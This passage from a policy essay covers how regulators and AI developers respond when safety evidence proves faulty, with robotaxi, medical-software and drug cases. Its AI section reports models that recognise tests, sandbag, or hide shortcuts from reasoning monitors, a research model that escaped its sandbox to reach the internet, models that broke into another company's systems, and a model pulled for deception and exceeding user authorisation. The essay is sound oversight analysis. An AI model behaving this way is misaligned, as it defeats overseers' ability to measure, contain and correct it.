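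These powers are not yet in use. Ministers brought the Act's permit scheme for passenger services into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. But the government did not plan to start the full authorisation scheme until the second half of 2027.

### Cruise and the problem of candour

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise did not at first show it video of the dragging.

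The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, as Automotive Fleet's *DMV Suspends Cruise Deployment in San Francisco* (2023) reported. Its grounds included that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, according to the list reproduced by the Motorcycle Riders Foundation. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, but it never resumed its driverless service. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

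The product was faulty, and the company was not candid. A regulator gets most of its information about a fleet from the company, so misleading evidence about one crash weakens every other claim based on the company's data. New software can't make that data more trustworthy, so the regulator may need to collect its own evidence.

### Waymo's repairs

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has twice repaired its software without fixing the problem. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* describes a letter from the Austin school district listing 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. At least five violations came after a software update meant to prevent them. Waymo announced a recall in December 2025, but the cars stayed on the road.

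In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

In May 2026, Waymo voluntarily stopped freeway rides because its cars were driving into closed construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents and 3,871 recalled vehicles. Waymo began returning to freeways on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

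According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which describes Waymo's recall filing, eleven more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco.

The DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from California's freeways on 11 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the agency's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states and recalled all 4,488 of its cars, though it had no permanent remedy yet. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the freeway incidents.

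The California DMV barred Waymo from freeways despite the company's overall safety record. Waymo claimed 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026), and an analysis in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found that its crash rate per mile was falling. The ban was still reasonable, because an average over all driving is weak evidence about how safely the cars handle closed lanes. It also targeted the danger, since Waymo could still operate on city streets.

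CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that, according to the DMV, the November incidents came after Waymo had made its corrections. The evidence for the summer's repair must therefore have been wrong or insufficient. It is not publicly known whether a simulator was at fault. The DMV now wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, but it has not published a required failure rate.

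If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes it approaches, Waymo would need 3,000 approaches without an incursion, by the 3/n rule. A simulator could run those quickly, but the results would be valid only if its closed lanes had missing cones and half-hidden signs, as real ones do. As with the piping benchmarks, the DMV could test the simulator by checking that the old, faulty software still fails in a simulation of the November closures.

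### What was at fault in each case

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan, China, and local police said the likely cause was a system fault. Authorities suspended Baidu's service in the city and stopped issuing new driverless permits nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Other companies could keep running the cars they had, so the freeze limited growth but did not reduce the risk from cars already in service.

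| Case | What stopped | What was at fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Driverless cars in California | Product and candour |
| Waymo and school buses, from late 2025 | Nothing, as the cars only got new software | Product, and apparently the evidence for the repair |
| Baidu, March 2026 | Service in Wuhan and new permits across China | Product, according to police |
| Waymo and flooded roads, April and May 2026 | Some driving in bad weather, and service in parts of Texas and Georgia | Product |
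| Waymo on freeways, May 2026 | Freeway rides, voluntarily | Product |
| Waymo on freeways, November 2026 | Freeway rides, by order in California and voluntarily elsewhere | Product, and the evidence for the repair |

None of these fleets stopped solely because of a faulty simulator or test method, and there seems to be no public case of a fleet that did. Companies have little reason to publicise flaws in their own simulators, so regulators mostly learn of problems from how the cars behave on the road.

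### How the United States classifies medical recalls

Much of the software that diagnoses patients or guides their treatment counts as a medical device, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. When a product on the market may be unsafe, FDA staff carry out a health hazard evaluation. They ask whether the product has already hurt anyone, which patients are most at risk, how serious and how likely the harm is, and whether it would appear immediately or years later. The FDA then assigns the recall a class.

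| Class | Likely effect of using the product |
| --- | --- |
| I | A reasonable probability of death or serious harm |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm |
| III | Harm is unlikely |

In a recall, a company can correct a product in place, for instance by updating its software, instead of removing it. This matters because removal can also harm patients. A hospital that switches off a program for spotting strokes on scans may take longer to treat strokes. When the FDA itself orders a device recall, the law bars it from taking the device from individual patients, or from hospitals if removal would be more dangerous than leaving the device in use.

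The evaluation is harder when only the validation data are wrong, because staff cannot use the validation study to judge how likely harm is. They have to rely on complaints, results from similar devices or a new test.

### The QRISK2 error in England

The QRISK2 formula estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. English general practitioners (GPs) use the result to decide whether to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. In 2016, the software company TPP found that the version built into its patient-record system, SystmOne, had been giving some wrong scores since 2009.

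The formula was sound. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that, according to TPP, the tool lacked some medical codes and there were errors in translating codes between two systems. The calculator could therefore enter a patient's history incorrectly when it filled in the form automatically. A doctor who cleared the form and typed in the details got the right score.

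QRISK2 was a medical product, not an assurance tool, but doctors used it much as engineers used PIPESTRESS, treating a low score as a reason to believe that a patient could safely go without treatment. The error could raise or lower scores, and its effect depended on how close a patient was to the 10% threshold for offering a statin. If a patient's true risk was 10.5% and the calculator gave 9.5%, the doctor might not offer one. An error of the same size in a patient at 25% would probably not have changed the decision.

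About 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or roughly 100 in each of 2,600 practices. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA, 2016) called the overall risk to these patients low.

In May the agency directed TPP to disable the calculator, and TPP had a corrected version working by 9 June. But pop-up messages had been warning doctors of possible inaccuracies for some months, according to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*. The delay is hard to excuse, because a correct version of QRISK2 was available free online.

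The agency told patients to keep taking their medicines while the calculator was stopped. Geddes's letter from NHS England to practices, *In full*, set priorities for the review. The first priority was untreated patients whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more, and untreated patients whose other conditions called for statins regardless of their score.

The review could not fully undo the error. TPP calculated the new scores from current records, so a higher score might only mean that the patient had aged. Some patients taking statins had a new score below 10%, but the drug itself might have lowered it. Doctors could not tell what the score would have been without treatment, and NHS England suggested that these patients choose between staying on the drug and trying a period without it.

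Finding past patients mattered more than restoring the calculator quickly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an untreated patient has a 20% risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years, and a statin would reduce that risk by a quarter. Delaying treatment by one month adds about a 1-in-2,400 chance of a heart attack or stroke, while delaying it by seven years adds about a 1-in-29 chance.

### Medicines suspended over bad test data

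European regulators have suspended medicines solely because the evidence for them was faulty. In 2015 the European Medicines Agency reviewed more than 1,000 generic medicines that GVK Biosciences had tested in Hyderabad, India. The tests were meant to show that each generic acted in the body like the original drug. French inspectors had found that staff falsified electrocardiograms in some of the studies, which cast doubt on the site's other data.

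The agency found enough support from other sources for over 300 of the products and recommended suspending about 700. It had no evidence that any of them was harmful or ineffective. Countries could keep a medicine on sale if patients critically needed it, and its maker then had 12 months to supply new data.

This case involved drugs rather than software, and falsification rather than an honest error. But it is a clearer example of suspension based on undercutting evidence than the 1979 shutdown, because in 1979 regulators already had signs of overstressed pipes. It was also an easier decision, because patients could usually switch to another maker's version of the same drug.

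### Updates, fallbacks and costs

Waymo can restrict its cars faster than it can permanently repair them. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars drove into a flooded road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) explains that Waymo tightened its weather and map restrictions across the fleet the same day, which it could do because it owns all the cars. On 8 May, a car misjudged a junction where police were directing traffic by hand, and Waymo did not finish updating the fleet until 6 November.

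| | Waymo's cars | QRISK2 in SystmOne |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest restriction | Same day, for flooded roads | Months after the first warnings |
| Repair | About six months for police hand signals | About a month after TPP disabled the tool |
| Earlier results | Nothing to correct after a safe trip | Up to 270,000 patients to review |
| Fallback | City streets or another taxi | The online calculator |
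| Who bears the cost of a stop | Waymo and its passengers | GP practices, at least at first |

The Wuhan failure left some passengers stranded in fast-moving traffic, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). As with aircraft, an operator suspending a fleet should normally let cars finish their trips or send them to a safe place to park.

The freeway ban costs Waymo money mainly because it makes airport trips slow. WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, calling those trips "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock". Passengers lose time, and those who switch to human drivers may face more danger if Waymo's safety figures are right. Most of the benefit goes to road workers, who lose almost nothing.

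After the QRISK2 error, doctors' practices had to review the patients, although TPP had supplied the faulty calculator. NHS England measured the extra work at a sample of practices, and TPP agreed to consider compensation. A contract that made the supplier pay for such reviews would give it a stronger reason to check its code translations before release. It might also make the supplier slower to admit an error, so the contract would also need a reporting deadline.

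## General-purpose AI models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs for their users. No regulator licenses these models before release in the way the NRC licenses reactors. The developer tests its own model, argues that it is safe enough and decides whether to release it. If one of the tests later proves faulty, the developer is also the first to decide whether to suspend a model that millions of people may already be using. In most of the public cases so far, developers have improved the test and left the model in service.

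### The evidence for releasing a model

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers give the model tasks related to a severe harm, such as breaking into a practice computer network. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts cyber ability into three tiers. The second includes automating a whole attack on "reasonably hardened targets". A low score is evidence that the model falls below a tier.

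Such tests produce too many answers for people to read, so developers score them with automated graders, which are programs or other AI models. Monitors check the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and its actions. Interpretability methods examine the activity inside the model rather than its output.

| Tool | What it helps to show | How it can make a model look too safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
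| Dangerous-capability evaluation | The model cannot do much harm | Testers fail to bring out its full ability |
| Automated grader | The test scores are right | It marks a dangerous success as a failure |
| Monitor of written reasoning | The model is not cheating or deceiving anyone | The reasoning leaves out what matters |
| Interpretability method | The model has no hidden harmful tendency | Nobody looked for the right internal signal |

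A monitor that watches a model in public use is a safeguard and therefore part of the system. It is an assurance tool when developers use its findings to decide whether a model is fit for release.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that assurance tools can support many claims. Its argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, has eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. If the tests prove faulty, the other three lines of support remain. But the experience of earlier models is probably weaker evidence than it looks, because their good record is partly based on similar tests.

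### Formal verifiers and rounding errors

Formal verifiers could in principle avoid the gaps in testing, but current ones work on neural networks far smaller than a general-purpose model. A typical proof shows that no slight change to an image will alter how a network classifies it.

Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results. In the standard 64-bit floating-point format, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes to 0 instead of 1. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard found images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had ruled out such errors. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues built networks for which rounding inside the verifier produced a false proof.

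Toolmakers responded with verifiers that allow for rounding, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that this is not enough, because the result also depends on the precision a particular computer uses and the order in which it does its sums. They were able to make every verifier they tested give wrong results. Other researchers planted known violations in networks to test whether verifiers would find them, and exposed bugs in three well-known tools.

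These were research networks, so nobody had to decide whether to suspend one in service. Most of the failures also required a network deliberately built to cause them, which makes an accidental failure much less likely. But a developer relying on such a proof should record the hardware and number format it covers, because the proof may not hold if the network is moved to a different chip.

### Models that recognise tests

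A test of behaviour is weak evidence if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes did this. The company said its measurements of this were imperfect, so the behaviour may be more common than researchers believe. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, which developers call sandbagging.

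The error can go in either direction. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* notes that a model that recognises a test sometimes acts more safely, but sometimes acts less safely, for example when it thinks the test measures its skill at deception. Removing phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from the instructions reduced sabotage, so the artificial wording had made the model look worse.

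Interpretability can partly check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic dampened the internal signals associated with recognising tests in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, and some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. The company still judged the model safe enough to release. It listed test recognition as a limitation of its evidence in its 2026 report, and kept its models in service while it worked on more realistic tests.

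Google took a similar course with Gemini 4 Argon. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reads Google's safety report as showing that the model recognises tests much more often than its predecessor, with mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers test recognition and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google initially restricted the model to vetted cybersecurity partners, but The Indian Express's *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* attributes this to the model's hacking ability.

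Keeping such models in service is easier to defend when the concern is everyday harms rather than rare ones. Millions of ordinary conversations are good evidence of how often a model gives bad advice, because nobody staged them. They provide little evidence of how it would act if it had a real chance to sabotage its developer, since few of them offer one. A model that recognizes when it is being tested can also distort many evaluations at once, much as one faulty stress-analysis code affected many safety systems in 1979.

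### Weak tests and faulty graders

In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or try several times and keep the best answer. Anthropic (2026) still includes the company's conclusion that it had probably not underestimated its models by much. The company began to track such gaps, and the models stayed in service.

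A grader that wrongly marks harmless answers as harmful makes a model look worse than it is, but one that wrongly marks correct answers as failures in a dangerous-capability test makes the model look safer than it is.

In 2025, Google's automated tests found that Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the company's content rules more often than the previous version, by 4.1% for text prompts and 9.6% for images. Liberal.gr's *Το νέο μοντέλο AI της Google εμφανίζει χαμηλότερες επιδόσεις στην ασφάλεια* reports that Google blamed false alarms for part of the decline, but accepted that the model sometimes broke the rules when a user explicitly asked it to. The model was then in preview, and Google later released it in full. A developer that blames false alarms for a bad result should have people check a random sample of the flagged answers and publish how many were flagged wrongly.

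A faulty test can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The grader had rejected answers such as 96.12 because it expected more decimal places, and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%. CORE-Bench measures scientific skill, so the correction gave no reason to restrict the model, but the same error in a test of hacking or weapons knowledge could have led a developer to judge a dangerous model safe.

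In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas, a problem its tests had missed. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the standard tests and a trial with some users had looked good, and that the company had no pre-release test for flattery. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began restoring the previous version four days after it started rolling out the update, and the change took about a day. It acted because users could see the bad behaviour, which was rebutting evidence. A gap in the tests alone might not have prompted the same response.

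### Training that makes reasoning less informative

Training can also damage a monitoring tool that used to work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, Google, 2026) describes a training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have shown a large improvement.

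Google cited the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. There is no public sign that it restricted a released model because of the accident. A developer that finds the same mistake after release should list the models that went through the affected training, then discount any evidence about them that came from reading their reasoning. Records of what the models did would still count as evidence.

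That discount may vary by task. According to thezvi, Argon can often defeat a monitor of its reasoning, but it performs worse on hard tasks when it does. Readable reasoning is therefore probably better evidence about difficult, long tasks than about easy ones.

### What OpenAI paused in 2026

OpenAI halted parts of its work twice in 2026 without suspending its public service. In July, during a cybersecurity test, its models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and says it reviewed each workload before letting it resume. In August, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's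 largest planned run stayed on hold longer.

The second halt began after a research model, on 20 September, found a gap in the barrier meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. A monitor detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and some research use of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

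OpenAI's released models remained available to the public throughout the pause. The faulty barrier was used to contain models during research, so the fault did not directly affect the evidence for releasing them. Pausing research also leaves existing users' access unchanged, so the pause is weak evidence of what the company would do if the safety case for a released model no longer held.

OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room that can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that research jobs in which models act as agents must have an approved safety case, and that the company already had separate means of taking down its public models. Under the company's August rules, if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This resembles the Energy Department's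 default, under which doubt is enough to restrict a facility.

In the autumn OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. The tests appear to have worked in that case, and no users lost access to a model.

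### What developers' own rules require

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI evaluates both unsafe behaviour and how easily monitors can detect it. These reviews control whether a model advances, so they are of limited help when a test proves faulty after the last review.

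The most relevant rule is in OpenAI's governance framework. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, the company will carry out a new risk assessment and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined". The framework's examples are a change in the model's abilities, a riskier use and a serious incident. It doesn't list a faulty evaluation, but one would fit the wording well.

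The six-monthly check might miss a faulty test, because OpenAI considers no update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. Finding a fault in a test changes only what people know about those capabilities. However, the framework requires OpenAI to record in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold, and OpenAI could list a fault in a named evaluation as one of them.

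OpenAI also reduces its dependence on any one test. It treats a model's test result as a lower limit on its ability, and has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule this out. In December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. A fault in a test matters much less if the safeguards are already in place whatever the test shows. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability may not be deployed until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, but eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules (*OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*).

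Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this commitment with regular reports and a statement that the company would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stop, the least careful ones will determine the pace of development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about the limits of what Anthropic would do alone is better than making a commitment it would not keep.

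| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine review | Decides every six months whether to update reports on its most capable models | Risk report every three to six months | Safety reports on individual models |
| Closest rule for a faulty evaluation | Reassess if the basis for accepting the risk is "materially undermined" | None specific, as extra reports follow from more capable models | Revise the safety case after release as tests and threat models change |
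| Must the model stop in the meantime? | Not stated | No, but the company may pause it | Not stated |
| Deadline for deciding | None | None | None |

Google's entries reflect its Frontier Safety Framework. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the framework as covering four areas of severe risk and taking a more exploratory approach to misalignment. None of the three companies has published an equivalent of the Energy Department's seven-day limit on investigating a doubt.

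A published risk estimate can change without any change in service. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate for one category of risk, which includes models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) notes that the company's staff were heavily using its most capable unreleased model. Unless a rule links each level to an action, readers cannot tell what a rise in level requires.

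Outside reviewers could find faults that a developer misses, if they have enough access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. OpenAI has since promised deeper access to four organisations. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is similar to Brookhaven's check of the replacement stress codes for the NRC.

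### Planning corrections before release

O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed a fuller set of responses in *Deployment Corrections* (2023). A developer could block certain users, limit how often people use a model, remove a feature, forbid some uses or shut the model down. The paper recommends preparing these measures before release, monitoring for problems afterwards, and planning how to restore service. It also advises developers to keep control of access to the model and to warn business customers that interruptions may happen, which would let a hospital, for example, arrange a fallback.

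Those measures still need something to trigger them. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), by Cârlan and colleagues, suggests connecting each claim in a safety case to measurements that staff keep collecting after release. If a measurement crosses a set limit, software identifies the claims that depend on it, and people review them. The paper works through an example about cyberattacks. If a claim depends on a model completing fewer than 20% of a set of hacking tasks, a new result of 30% would flag both that claim and the decision to release the model for review.

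The most useful measurements for catching a tool flaw would be of the tools themselves. A developer could track how often human experts disagree with the automated grader, how often the model mentions being tested, and how much its score rises when testers give it more time. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) took a step in this direction by including a section on why its automated evaluation and monitoring tools deserved trust. But a dynamic safety case can only flag links that someone has recorded. If two evaluations share a grader and nobody has recorded it, the software will treat them as independent.

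### Powers under EU and state law

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can be fined. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A faulty test alone might not meet that standard, but it could give the Commission reason to request documents and evaluate the model itself.

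Article 79, which has applied since the same date, concerns AI systems, meaning products such as a chatbot or a hiring program. A national authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority can require its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days.

Article 20 of the EU AI Act deals best with undercutting evidence. The provider of a high-risk system must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it if the provider has "reason to consider" that the system does not comply. But the article covers only high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and not the general-purpose model behind them. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the "digital omnibus" amendments move the date for most such uses to December 2027.

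US state laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. An evaluation fault that has caused no harm does not by itself count as such an incident, and the law has no procedure for ordering a model off the market. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours from January 2027. An Illinois law will add yearly independent audits from 2028, and auditors could catch a faulty evaluation if they examine the tests as well as the paperwork.

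A state can also sue the developer. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging a culture of putting growth ahead of safety and citing 80 incidents. A court can penalize a developer for ignoring a known flaw, but a lawsuit is too slow to determine what should happen to the model in the first week.

### An invented case: a cyber test that was too easy to pass

Suppose a developer tests a model on 50 hacking tasks and sets its danger threshold at 20%. The model completes three tasks, or 6%, and the developer releases it. Two months later, an engineer notices that the test allowed only one attempt at each task, although real users can try as often as they like.

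The old result is not enough to determine how the model would score with ten attempts per task. If the model has a 6% chance of success on each attempt at every task, and attempts are independent, it would succeed at least once on about 46% of the tasks (1 − 0.94¹⁰). If it can always do three of the tasks and never the other 47, its score would stay at 6%. The threshold lies within this range, so the old result no longer supports the safety claim, though the claim may still be true. A full retest will take three weeks.

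The developer has four options in the meantime. Let H be the expected weekly harm from misuse of the model if nothing changes, in millions of dollars. Assume that half of the misuse the developer prevents will move to another company's equally capable model. This figure and the others are invented.

| Option | Misuse stopped on this model | Weekly cost to other users | Total weekly harm and cost | Cheapest when H is |
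| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | None | 0 | H | Below 2.5 |
| Tighter access to cyber tasks | 80% | 1 | 0.6H + 1 | 2.5 to 280 |
| Return to the earlier model | 90% | 15 | 0.55H + 15 | 280 to 900 |
| Withdrawal with no replacement | 100% | 60 | 0.5H + 60 | Above 900 |

Tighter access is the best choice in a wide range of cases because it stops most of the misuse and affects few other users. The developer could block hacking tasks for everyone except vetted security teams, much as Google first limited Argon. Like a power limit on a reactor, an access limit works only if it lowers the risk in question. Closing the service to new customers, for example, would do little to stop misuse by existing ones.

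The 80% figure also has to come from evidence that doesn't depend on the faulty test, such as a separate trial in which skilled people try to get past the block. If the block stops only 20% of misuse, going back to the earlier model is better once H passes about 40.

But the earlier model may have passed the same one-attempt test, so the developer should retest that model first to find out whether a safe fallback exists. The developer should tighten access on the first day, ask outside experts for a rough range for H, and start the retest with a random sample of tasks. It should also announce a date by which it will return to the earlier model, or withdraw both, unless the new results support keeping the current one. If the first ten tasks show the model well above the threshold, the developer has rebutting evidence and should not wait for the other 40.

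### How AI models differ from reactors

A developer can switch models far faster than an owner can shut down and restart a reactor. If stopping and restarting a model is inexpensive, the developer can justify a brief halt on weaker evidence than a reactor owner would need. The halt still disrupts businesses whose products rely on the model, so developers should keep an older, well-tested version ready to run.

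Copies of a model also fail in the same ways, as driverless cars with the same software do, and a person who discovers how to misuse one copy can tell others. Because the copies are the same, one correction can protect all users if the developer controls every copy.

Users and misusers can move to another model within minutes, so the invented case assumed that half of the misuse would move. Each boundary in the last column of the table would fall by half if none of it moved, while no measure by one developer would reduce the harm if all of it did. The movement of misuse to other models is a real objection to stopping alone, and Anthropic changed its policy for this reason. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them stops. The NRC avoided this problem in 1979 by sending its questions to every plant. An AI developer that finds a flaw in a shared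 test can at least warn the others, so that they check their own models before its users move to them. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, which could handle such warnings.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. Their developers publish the files that people need to run the model on their own computers. If the evaluation later proves faulty, the developer can remove the files from its site and ask hosting companies to do the same, but it can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded. A recall order would have the same limit. None of the four options in the invented case would work fully, so the evidence has to be stronger before release. Before publishing the files, a developer could offer the model for some months through its own service, where it can still correct mistakes.

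Nobody has agreed on how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, but does not state what yearly probability of such an incident would be too high. Without that number, a developer cannot calculate a time limit as an airline can.

OpenAI has proposed common limits on models' ability, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. Perplexity also does not measure a model's safeguards or who uses it, which affect the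 harm as much as its ability does.
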